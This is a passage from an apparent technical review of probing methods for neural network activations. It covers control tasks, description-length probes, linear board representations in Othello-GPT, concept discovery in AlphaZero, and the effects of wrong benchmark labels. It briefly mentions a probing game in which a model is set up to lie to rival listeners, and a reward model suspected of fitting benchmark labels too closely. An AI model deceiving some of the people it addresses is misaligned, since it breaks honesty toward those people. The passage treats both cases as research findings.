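This answer is correct if the question is about any decoder, but it fails if the question is about the model, because mutual information is the same for a trained transformer and an untrained one. If learning and reading are the same thing, a perfect probe could not distinguish the two networks. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and say that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, not about the activations. They concede that Hewitt and Liang may instead have been interested in how easily a probe can extract the information.

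Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task itself. It removes ambiguity, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one control tag. The best possible solution is therefore a lookup table that needs no training, and a researcher who maximises selectivity is choosing probes that are bad at memorising. They ask why anyone should penalise memorising words, since it is a large part of knowing a language. The best answer is that the control task is meant to show whether the probe could have done the memorising itself, in which case it can't be credited to the model.

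Their own alternative, the control function, leaves the labels alone and degrades the activations. It swaps each word's BERT vector for one that depends only on the word, and measures how much uncertainty about the label this adds:

gain = H(T | word vector) − H(T | BERT vector)

For English parts of speech, the probe on fastText's word vectors left 0.39 bits of uncertainty and the probe on BERT left 0.23, a gain of 0.16 bits out of 3.61. For the type of grammatical relation between two words, the gain was 0.55 bits out of 4.48, or 12%, the largest share in any of the eleven languages. Both sides of the dispute therefore agree that a probe can remove most of the uncertainty in tagging using only the word's identity.

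Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to settle the matter. They first defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction by rearranging the formula behind the lower bound:

probe's cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T; R) + bits the probe wastes

A probe's loss can be low because the activations are informative or because the probe wastes little of their information. The formula is correct, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from it. The waste can't be negative, so a better probe never adds information that the activations lack. The ambiguity does make it hard to compare two models by their probes' losses, but that is a smaller problem than the one Hewitt and Liang raised.

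Zhu and Rudzicz then compare control tasks with control functions. If both use cross-entropy, each estimates the information in the activations with almost the same error:

error = bits wasted on the real task − bits wasted on the control + a constant

The constant is zero for control functions. Both methods are accurate when the probe fits the real task and the control equally well, which nobody can check directly. Zhu and Rudzicz tested whether the methods agree in practice by training probes on multilingual BERT with over 10,000 settings and ranking them by each criterion. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They call this high agreement because the correlation is about as weak (0.06 to 0.18) between either criterion measured in accuracy and the same criterion measured in bits. But correlations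 this low suggest that the rankings are nearly unrelated, and that a researcher who picks a probe by one criterion can't assume it would do well on the other.

### Paying for the probe

Description-length probing measures how easily a probe can extract labels from activations. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message because labels to which it assigns high probability take few bits to send. Bob also needs the probe, so the total includes the bits needed to describe it.

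In the online version, Alice never sends the probe itself:

1. She sends a small first block of labels at full price, which is log₂ K bits each for K possible labels.
2. Both of them train the same probe on the labels sent so far. They have agreed on its design, its training method and the random seed, so they end up with identical weights.
3. Alice uses this probe to encode the next, larger block. The cost is the probe's cross-entropy loss on that block.
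4. They retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat until no labels are left.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes/no labels. The first 100 take 100 bits to encode. If the probe's loss is then 0.6 bits per label on the next 100, 0.4 on the next 200 and 0.3 on the last 600, the total is 100 + 60 + 80 + 180 = 420 bits. With a harder pattern, the losses might be 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, for a total of 660 bits. Even if both probes end up equally accurate after enough further training, the second needed more examples to get there, so its total is higher.

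In the other version, the variational code, Alice sends the weights explicitly. If a weight can vary without harming the predictions, she can send it less precisely, using fewer bits. The training method removes units that don't improve the predictions enough to justify the bits needed to send their weights.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment with the larger network. Code lengths here are for the online version, in thousands of bits:

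| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Code length, real | Code length, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors without context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, yet the random tags took 1.7 times as many bits to encode. At layer 1, they took more than five times as many. The variational code shows that the extra bits arise because random tags need a larger probe. At layer 1, it cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones. Code length was also less sensitive to the choice of probe. When Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on layer 0, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave shorter codes for the real tags.

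They also compared ELMo with a version that had random weights above the word vectors. On a larger tagging dataset, a probe on the first layer scored 97.8% with the trained weights and 95.7% with the random ones. The difference in online code length was proportionally much larger, at 192 for the trained weights and 294 for the random ones. But code length doesn't always rank the two networks correctly. For coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code at layer 2 was slightly shorter for the random network (54.3 against 56.8), although the trained one was more accurate.

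Description length is the most convincing response to the dispute, because it allows any probe but penalizes complexity. Like Bayesian mutual information, it accounts for the difficulty of learning from a limited number of labels, and it depends on the probe's design and the size of the dataset. It is therefore useful for comparing two models or two layers, but it can't set a limit on what either one represents.

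### When the control task depends on the model

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, ran into a contradiction between the two kinds of baseline. Instead of attaching a classifier to the activations, they had the language model GPT-2 answer the probing question itself. The model receives a sentence, a separator and the word in question, and then chooses among special label tokens. Its weights stay fixed. Li and colleagues train only a prefix, a set of 200 artificial tokens placed in front of the text, to steer the model towards the right kind of answer. They compared this with logistic regression and a neural-network probe, on trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights:

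| Probe | Real tags, trained | Control tags, trained | Real tags, random weights | Control tags, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 13.14% | 7.66% |
| Neural network | 94.01% | 69.58% | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Logistic regression | 89.56% | 48.75% | 38.84% | 35.76% |

With random weights, prompting scored the lowest of the three probes on the real tags, hardly better than the 12.58% from always guessing the most common tag. This suggests that the prefix learns almost nothing by itself. But on the control task with trained GPT-2, prompting scored the highest of the three, at 74.48%. Its selectivity was therefore only 19.80 points, compared with 24.43 for the network and 40.81 for logistic regression.

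Li and colleagues conclude that accuracy on control tasks depends on the model's activations as well as the probe. They dispute the assumption that random labels can't be in the activations. If that were true, all of the control accuracy would come from the probe, and the probe should do about as well on any model. But when they randomised the model's weights, the control accuracy of prompting, one of their three probes, fell from 74.48% to 7.66%, and the other two also dropped.

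A word's control tag depends only on the word, so once the researchers have randomly assigned the tags, any activations that identify the word also determine its tag. The model lacks only the table that links words to tags. Hewitt and Liang knew that a probe must first identify the word, and used this to explain the difference between ELMo's layers. But it also means that a high control score can come from a probe that can memorize many word-tag pairs or from activations in which words are easy to tell apart.

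The random-weight baseline is ambiguous too. A prefix steers computations the model has already learned, and a random network has none to steer. Li and colleagues offer a similar explanation. So prompting might fail on a random network but still be able to learn a task inside a trained one. How much of the network is random also matters. Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights, and their neural-network probe fell to 47.89%. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors, and their neural-network probe still scored 97.1%. The models, data and training also differed, but a random baseline is hard to interpret without knowing which weights were random.

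### A causal test that random networks pass

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that interventions have the same problem. In an intervention, researchers change the model's activations and check whether its output changes as a hypothesis predicts, rather than testing whether a probe can predict a property.

One of their tasks uses short texts that introduce two people, say Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana". A simple algorithm for the task has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and outputs the other name. To test whether a model works like this, the researchers proceed as follows:

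1. Run the model on two texts and save the activations at one layer.
2. Convert both sets of activations to new coordinates with an invertible function, the alignment map. Some of these coordinates are supposed to hold the variable.
3. Copy those coordinates from the second text into the first, convert back, and let the model finish its run.
4. Count a success if the model gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same swap.

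Researchers train the alignment map by gradient descent to succeed as often as possible, then score it on a held-out test set. They normally allow only linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues also tried invertible neural networks.

With these nonlinear maps, Pythia language models with random weights scored close to 100%, even though they can't do the task. The trained 31- and 70-million-parameter versions can't do it either, but Sutter and colleagues could still match them to the algorithm, though less closely. In a second experiment, a small network had to decide whether the vectors in two pairs had the same relation, either equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With random weights, it passed the test more than 80% of the time under the most complex map.

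Sutter and colleagues also prove that, with no limit on the map, any algorithm fits any network that meets certain conditions. Different inputs must give different activations at every layer, every output must be reachable from every layer, and the network must solve the task. The last condition excludes the random networks, so the evidence about them is experimental. The proof also assumes complete knowledge of the network and doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data.

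When the test texts contained names that didn't appear in the training texts, the learned maps failed. They had fitted the particular names instead of a general rule, and an ordinary split into training and test texts had hidden this. Linear maps gave more sensible results. For the 410-million-parameter model, they came close to a perfect score only once the model had finished training, roughly in step with its ability to do the task. Sutter and colleagues take this as an intuitive point in favour of linear maps, but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task.

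Barez and colleagues draw on these results to distinguish properties "computable from" the activations from those "encoded in" them. They advise researchers to use the simplest probe that works, compare it with a probe on random activations, and be cautious when only a nonlinear probe succeeds. They also warn that a complex probe may construct a property out of random noise, probably because the test set is too small. That can happen by luck, but a random network's activations are better described as a scrambled copy of the input than as noise. A strong enough probe can unscramble them and solve the task on a test set of any size.

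### A control for position

The choice of control depends on the shortcut a researcher wants to rule out. Hewitt and Liang controlled for word identity. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, needed to control for position.

They studied chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They saved the activations at every token of that reasoning and inserted them, one token at a time, into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. If the model then answered correctly, they labelled the activations "recovering", and otherwise "failed". They then trained a linear probe to predict this label. On questions it had not seen in training, the probe's average AUROC over 25 reasoning tasks was 0.836 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.796 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

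Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore score above chance just by working out how far along a token is. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained control probes on two kinds of altered labels:

- The origin control gives each position one random label, shared by all questions. It follows Hewitt and Liang's design, with positions in place of words.
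- The within-position control takes the real labels of all the activations at a given position and shuffles them. The success rate at each position stays the same, but it is now random which question succeeds.

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

For Llama, selectivity against the within-position control is 0.836 − 0.552 = 0.284. Selectivity against this control was positive for every task in both models. Predicting from the success rate at each position scores only about 0.05 above chance, so position explains little of the probe's score. The origin control was harder to beat. On a causal judgement task, it scored slightly higher than Qwen's probe, which scored 0.524.

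This design is better than a generic random-label test because it targets a shortcut the researchers knew was available, but it doesn't rule out others. Shuffling mixes the labels of easy and hard questions, so a probe that only recognised easy questions would also do well on the real labels and badly on the shuffled ones. Ruling that out would require another control that shuffles labels within each question.

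### Selectivity and the three ceilings

Selectivity doesn't matter for a ceiling on probes of the same form. The best linear rule, for example, sets the ceiling for linear probes whether it relies on grammar or on a memorised word list.

Choosing a probe by its selectivity underestimates the highest accuracy any decoder could reach. In Hewitt and Liang's main comparison, the most selective probe for dependency edges had an accuracy of 90.4%, while the most accurate one reached 94.7% with a selectivity of only 1.3. Treating the first figure as the limit would put it at least 4.3 percentage points too low. Pimentel and colleagues' advice to use the strongest probe available is right for estimating this limit.

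Selectivity matters when a probe is used to measure what the model knows, because the risk there is overestimating it. A low control score makes it unlikely that the probe relied on the kind of memorisation the control tests for, but the probe may still have computed part of the task itself. For example, Lee and Kondor's product probe predicted subject–verb agreement well for pairs of words that the model had never processed together. Such a probe has few parameters and would probably be poor at memorising random labels, so it could be highly selective while computing the whole comparison itself.

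Selectivity doesn't measure how much of a probe's score comes from the model. A neural-network probe that reaches 97.3% on real tags and 92.8% on random ones has a selectivity of 4.5 points, but ELMo may have contributed more than that. Accuracy on random tags shows what the probe can learn when it has to, and a probe trained on real tags may have found an easier way to predict them. Low selectivity therefore leaves open whether the score came from ELMo or from the probe learning the task itself.

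Probes for truth need their own control, because whole statements rarely recur between training and test data. For statements about which country a city is in, a researcher could give each city a fixed random label and measure how well a probe learns those labels. The risk that a probe learns the task itself also varies with the subject. Training on 600 labelled statements can't teach a probe where other cities are, so if it judges statements about new cities correctly, the geographical knowledge has to come from the model. But a few hundred labelled film reviews may be enough for a probe to learn that "dreadful" goes with a negative verdict, and that word is in the input whether or not the model has understood the review. Burns and colleagues' average of 83.7% for the labelled probe covers datasets of both kinds, so the probe's own learning may account for more of the score on some datasets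 than on others.

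## Can the choice of label categories hide what a model represents?

A supervised probe can only sort activations into the categories a researcher chose for the labels. If the model organises the same information differently, a linear probe may score badly even though every label is correct. The clearest case is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone.

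### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on a 64-square board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so a square can go back and forth between black and white during a game.

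In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares in the order of play, and the model was trained only to predict the next square. It received no information about colours, rules or the shape of the board. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorised games can't explain this, because another copy trained without any games that opened with C5, about a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

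Which moves are legal depends on the discs already on the board, so Li and colleagues trained probes on the model's activations to classify each square as black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be right 53% of the time. Linear probes reached 79.6% at the best layer, not far above the 73.3% they reached on a copy of the model with random weights. A two-layer neural-network probe reached 98.3%. In principle, it could have computed the board from the moves itself, but it reached only 74.6% on the random copy. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

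Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, returned to the same model and changed the labels. They described each disc relative to the player whose turn it was. On odd-numbered moves, black discs were "mine" and white discs "yours", and on even-numbered moves it was the other way round. A linear probe with these labels was almost perfect:

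| Method | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on a network with random weights | 37% |
| Most common label for each square at each move | 61.8% |
| Linear probe, black/white/empty | 75.0% |
| Two-layer probe, black/white/empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe, mine/yours/empty | 99.6% |

The 37% is close to random guessing among three labels and worse than always answering "empty", so the earlier figure of 73.3% is a more useful baseline for a random network. But the 73.3% is for the old labels, so it doesn't show how well a random network would do with the new ones.

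Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer model and found nearly the same gap, with 75.8% for the old labels and 99.5% for the new ones. They explain that the new labels suit the task because the model has to predict moves for both players in turn. A legal move traps the opponent's discs between the player's own, whichever colour the player has, so a model that records "mine" and "yours" can apply the same rule on every move.

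### Why a linear probe fails on black and white

Let s be 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be 1 on odd moves and −1 on even ones. The colour of the disc depends on both:

| | "Mine" (s = 1) | "Yours" (s = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Odd move (t = 1) | Black | White |
| Even move (t = −1) | White | Black |

Suppose the activations contain s and t, and a linear probe calls a disc black when w₁s + w₂t + b is above zero. For the two black cases, it needs

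w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0

Adding these gives 2b > 0. For the two white cases, it needs

w₁ − w₂ + b < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

which add up to 2b < 0. No choice of weights satisfies all four conditions. This is the exclusive-or problem, which also defeated the linear probe in the earlier example where the label is "yes" when a equals b. A neural-network probe can solve it with two hidden units, max(0, s + t − 1) and max(0, −s − t − 1), whose sum is 1 for a black disc and 0 for a white one.

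The linear probe may therefore reach 75% accuracy with almost no information about colour. A square stays occupied once someone has played on it, so whether it is empty depends only on which moves are in the list. A linear probe can read that easily. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 53% + 47%/2 = 76.5% of the time.

Garg reached a similar result by comparing the probes with a floor, the score a probe could get from the discs' original placement while ignoring all flips. Probes for black, white and empty didn't improve on this floor (the difference was −0.001). Probes for "mine" and "yours" improved on it by 0.18, which was 93% of the possible improvement.

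More labelled games would not have revealed the problem. The black and white labels were all correct, and Nanda and colleagues had 3.5 million game sequences for their own linear probes, which stopped improving after about 100,000 training samples. A plot of the black/white probe's accuracy against the number of labels would have levelled off near 75%, just as it would if the activations didn't contain the colours.

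So 75% was roughly a ceiling for probes of the same form, but only with one set of labels. The activations identify the move number, which is enough to translate "black" into "mine" or "yours" and back, so an unrestricted decoder would do equally well with either set. Usable information, however, depends on how the labels fit the probe family.

### Editing the board

Accurate probes don't prove that the model uses the board to choose its moves. To test this, Li and colleagues changed the colour of one disc in the activations and checked whether the predicted moves changed to match. They adjusted the activations in small steps towards the point where the two-layer probe would report the new board:

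x′ = x − α × (gradient of the probe's loss on the new board)

Here x is the activation vector at the latest move and α is the step size. They repeated the edit at each of the later layers, because information from before the edit would otherwise reach those layers and partly undo it. If the new board had, say, eight legal moves, they took the model's top eight predictions and counted an error for every illegal move among them and every legal move missing from them.

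Nanda and colleagues used the same test but simply added the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at each layer. They also tried removing a disc. The average number of errors per position was:

| Edit | No intervention | Two-layer probe | Linear directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

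Both kinds of edit worked, which is strong evidence that the model uses a representation of the board. Li and colleagues also edited the activations to match boards that no legal game could produce, which reduced the errors from 2.59 to 0.06. But the edits don't show which labels fit the model better. At any single move, turning a black disc white also turns "mine" into "yours" or the reverse, so an edit based on the black/white probe could change the activations in much the same way. The evidence for the new labels is that a much simpler probe can recover them and that adding a single fixed direction to the activations is enough to change a disc.

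*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) checks for a second linear copy of the board. It removes the probe's two directions for each square at layer 5, then trains a new probe. The new probe's accuracy is 33%, compared with 99.4% before the removal, so that layer probably has no other copy that a linear probe could read.

The board doesn't explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that the model has simpler rules for late positions, where few squares are empty and most of the empty ones are legal moves. Editing the model's representation of the board still changed its predictions in these positions. In a one-layer model that predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, Hazineh and colleagues could read the board with a linear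 probe, but editing that representation did not change the model's predictions in the expected way.

### How to find better labels

The large gap between the linear and two-layer probes was a clue that the labels might be wrong for the model, although superposition and other kinds of nonlinearity can also produce such a gap. A researcher could have investigated by training one linear probe on odd moves and another on even moves. "Black" would have had a constant meaning within each group, so both probes should have scored close to 99%. The directions for black and white would have been reversed between the two probes, which would have suggested the new labels.

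This only works if someone thinks of the right variable to split by. For truth, that variable might be the type of listener, as in Jayabahu's game, where a model should tell allies the truth and lie to rivals. The secret bit is the exclusive-or of the expected answer and the type of listener. If a model stored only those two things, a linear probe for the bit would fail in the same way as the black/white probe. But Jayabahu's probe trained on both types of listener succeeded, so that model also had the bit in a form that a linear probe could read.

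Relabelling was unusually easy for Othello because a short program can calculate the true board from the list of moves, and converting the labels requires only the move number. A researcher studying whether a model believes a political claim has no such program, and may not know what other information to combine with the claim's label.

Too much freedom to relabel is also a problem. If we label examples by which side of a random linear boundary their activations fall on, a linear probe can learn the labels almost perfectly, whether or not they mean anything. New labels therefore need evidence beyond a high probe score. The new labels for Othello-GPT have such evidence, because they follow a simple rule that suits the task and edits based on them have the expected effect.

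Even with good evidence, more than one description may be reasonable. Nanda and colleagues imagine a physics model with a neuron that holds the squared distance between two objects, a quantity that appears in Newton's law of gravity. A researcher who labels examples with the distance will call this representation nonlinear, while one who uses the squared distance will call it linear.

### Categories that nobody had thought to label

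The labels "mine" and "yours" reorganised information that researchers were already looking for. Nanda and colleagues also found a category they had not expected: whether a disc had been flipped on the latest move. Linear probes for it reached an F1 score of 97.1% (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms). They also scored the model's predictions against a board with one of those discs unflipped. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for that disc reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

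In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) looked for other features in their own Othello model using sparse autoencoders, which need no labels. Some features, mostly in layers 2 to 4, predicted whether a disc was stable, meaning that no later move could flip it. The results varied between training runs, and they acknowledge that these features might track simpler patterns, such as discs in corners or on edges.

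Chess is a harder test because strong programs may use ideas that human players don't have. Human concepts still cover part of what these programs represent. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could predict many human concepts from its activations. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues probed a 270-million-parameter chess transformer for six concepts, such as control of the centre. Their best method was about 80–85% accurate in early layers but typically 50–65% accurate by layer 15.

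Lomasov and colleagues interpret the decline as a drift towards "alien" representations. This is possible, but Othello-GPT suggests that the later layers may still contain the human concepts in a form these probes can't read. There were also few labelled positions for activations with 1,024 dimensions, and the most flexible probe did worse than the two linear methods, so its failure isn't good evidence that the information was gone.

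### Finding chess concepts without human labels

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that no human had labelled. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, and this search also supplies examples of worse ones. For each position, Schut and colleagues took the preferred continuation and several inferior ones, and looked for a direction v that satisfied

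v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred and inferior continuations. They favoured directions with few non-zero entries, to keep each concept as simple as possible. This is similar to training a linear probe, except that AlphaZero's own preferences replace the human labels.

Many such directions were useless or already familiar, so they applied two filters:

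1. **Can another program learn the concept?** They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. If it didn't improve enough, they rejected the concept.
2. **Is the concept new?** They tried to reconstruct the direction from the main directions of variation in AlphaZero's games, and then from those in grandmasters' games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better reconstruction.

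The first stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the second removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2%.

They then tested whether people could learn these concepts. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. No one told them what the concepts were. In one puzzle, AlphaZero used its bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated the bishop to a square it could have reached immediately. The lost time was worthwhile because the pawn move weakened the black king, which made a later queen sacrifice possible.

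| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. With only four players, this is a proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues say. The grandmasters may also have learned to look for surprising moves in general. A control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would have helped to rule this out. The experiment with an early version of AlphaZero did include such a control, and that version learned the concept faster from positions that involved the concept than from random ones.

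Nobody could have trained a supervised probe for these concepts at the outset, because nobody could have labelled the positions. Once the method has found a direction and some clear examples, someone could use them to train an ordinary probe. But the method can find only linear directions, so it could miss a concept just as the black/white probe missed colour. It also depends on a search that ranks continuations, which has no obvious equivalent for most questions about a language model's knowledge.

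### Do researchers need new words?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that the problem goes beyond choosing the wrong labels. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so even a concept that both seem to share will differ in its details. In their view, probes are useful mainly for concepts that people already have. Their example is a "sentiment neuron", whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Naming it after a human concept encourages researchers to assume that the two match, while a new word would remind them to check.

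One objection is that ordinary language can describe any new concept, given enough words. Hewitt and colleagues agree that this may be true, but argue that a long description is hard to reuse and combine. People could manage without the word "house", but they would struggle to talk about houseboats and courthouses. Another objection is that the differences will disappear as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues expect them to grow once models do things that people can't.

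They also tested a way to create new words by adding a token to a Gemma model's vocabulary and training only that token's vector. One token made the model follow instructions about length more often, and another made its answers more varied. A third was meant to capture the model's own concept of a good response. The model rated its own answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when prompted for extremely "good" ones in this sense, compared with 3.2 when prompted for the opposite.

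These experiments show that a new token can carry a preference, but they don't show that English lacks the words for it. Length and variety already have names, and the third token was trained on the model's ratings of quality, which is also a familiar idea. Othello-GPT doesn't show that English lacks the words either, because "mine" and "yours" are everyday words that researchers had not tried. The AlphaZero concepts are a better example, since Schut and colleagues admit that their descriptions may not fully capture them. But the grandmasters could still discuss AlphaZero's plans in ordinary chess terms. One called a move useful because it protected a pawn and stopped a knight from reaching a particular square.

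## What do wrong or biased human labels do to the measured limit?

In Othello, a short program can calculate the correct label for every square. For most questions about truth, safety or the quality of an answer, people supply the labels and get some wrong. Errors in the test set distort a probe's score, and errors in the training set can change what the probe learns.

### Errors in the test labels

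Suppose 10% of the test labels on a yes/no task are wrong, and the errors are independent of everything else about the examples. A perfect probe disagrees with every wrong label, so it scores 90%. A probe that is right 95% of the time scores

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86%

The second term is there because a wrong probe agrees with a wrong label. In general, if a share e of the labels is wrong, a probe with true accuracy A scores

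measured accuracy = e + (1 − 2e)A

Independent errors therefore shrink the gaps between probes' measured accuracies without changing the probes' order. With 10% errors, a true gap of five points shrinks to four. If the two labels are equally common, AUROC follows the same formula, so a perfect ranking scores 0.9 at that error rate. If 5% of the labels that Burns and colleagues used were independently wrong, their supervised probe's 83.7% would correspond to a true accuracy of 87.4%.

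Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong because the labellers believe that a country's largest city is always its capital. A probe that copies the labellers scores 100% against these labels but is right only 90% of the time. A label-free method that found the truth would score 90%, so it would appear to fall ten points short of the supervised "ceiling", although it is ten points more accurate.

Even without knowing the pattern of the errors, a researcher can limit the damage. If a probe agrees with a share a of the labels, and a share q of the labels is right, its true accuracy lies between

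a + q − 1 and 1 − |a − q|

If a probe scores 83.7% on labels that are 95% right, its true accuracy is between 78.7% and 88.7%, so a label-free method that scores a few points lower could be more accurate. A score higher than the share of labels that are right is a warning sign, because the probe must be reproducing some of the labeling errors. For example, a probe that scores 97% on labels that are 90% right can't have a true accuracy above 93%.

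### Errors in the training labels

Independent errors do less harm in training. Let η be the probability that a statement is true given its activations. If labellers flip each label with probability e, the probability that the label is "true" becomes

e + (1 − 2e)η

When e is below one half, this quantity is above one half exactly when η is. The best classifier for the noisy labels is therefore also the best classifier for the true labels, so a probe can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

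In a difference-of-means probe, randomly flipping a fraction e of the labels mixes the two groups and moves their averages closer together. If the two labels are equally common, the difference between the averages shrinks from θ, its value with correct labels, to (1 − 2e)θ, but its direction stays the same. The random variation in the averages stays about the same size, so the probe needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many examples to find the direction equally well. This is 1.6 times as many with 10% errors and 25 times as many with 40%.

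Wrong labels harm logistic regression more when examples are scarce, because it can then fit every label, including the wrong ones. A penalty on large weights makes this less likely.

Errors can also be one-sided. If labellers accept 30% of false statements but never reject a true one, a statement that is true with probability η is labelled "true" with probability 0.3 + 0.7η. This exceeds one half once η reaches about 0.29, so the probe accepts too many statements. The order of its scores doesn't change, so its AUROC against the truth can remain perfect.

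Labellers' error rate can vary between kinds of statement without changing the best unrestricted classifier, as long as they are right more often than wrong about every kind that the activations distinguish. The best linear classifier may still shift. If labellers are usually wrong about one of these kinds, the best classifier for their labels is wrong about it too, and more labels make the probe more confident in the mistake.

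Extra labellers help only with independent errors. If three people each make independent errors 20% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time. If all three share a misconception that affects 20% of the statements, the vote is still wrong on all of those.

### How many benchmark labels are wrong?

Recent audits have found very different error rates. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) examined 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, using answers from 114 models. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, describes how the chance of a correct answer rises with the test-taker's ability. If stronger models match the official answer less often than weaker ones do, the official answer is suspect. For each question, Land and Bikel fitted one curve on which a very strong model always matches the official answer and another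 on which it never does, and flagged the question if the second curve fitted better.

This flagged 874 questions, about 5% of those they could analyse. The share was under 1% for multiple-choice versions of the maths benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, and 32% for the hardest chat section of RM-Bench, which tests whether models can pick the better of two responses. The language model GPT-5.4 judged 81% of the flagged questions and 3% of the others to be mislabelled or to have no single best answer. Together, those figures imply that about 6% or 7% of all the questions have a bad label.

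Harder questions can have far more flaws. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, used experts and models to check all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected benchmark. Some revisions fixed the question or the explanation rather than a wrong answer.

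Other audits have checked only the most suspicious labels. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that the labelled answer was wrong for 238 of 998 cybersecurity questions, all chosen because at least half of the models had agreed on a different answer from the label. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) covers 8,552 pairs of chatbot responses that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. One model judged 191 of 450 suspicious pairs to be mislabelled, but three models agreed on only 38. For preferences like these, the error rate depends heavily on which judge is used.

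Land and Bikel trace most of the label errors they inspected to mechanical rules, such as counting a response as correct because it met a formatting requirement. Other errors were copied from older benchmarks. Skywork-Reward V2, a model that scores responses by how good people would find them, matched 78% of the suspect labels on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar models. Matching bad labels raised its score. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers may have optimised for them too closely.

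All these benchmarks are newer than the ten datasets of Burns and colleagues, so their error rates can't be used to correct the 83.7%. Audits based on disagreement between models and labels also miss mistakes that the models share with the labellers.

### The human simulator

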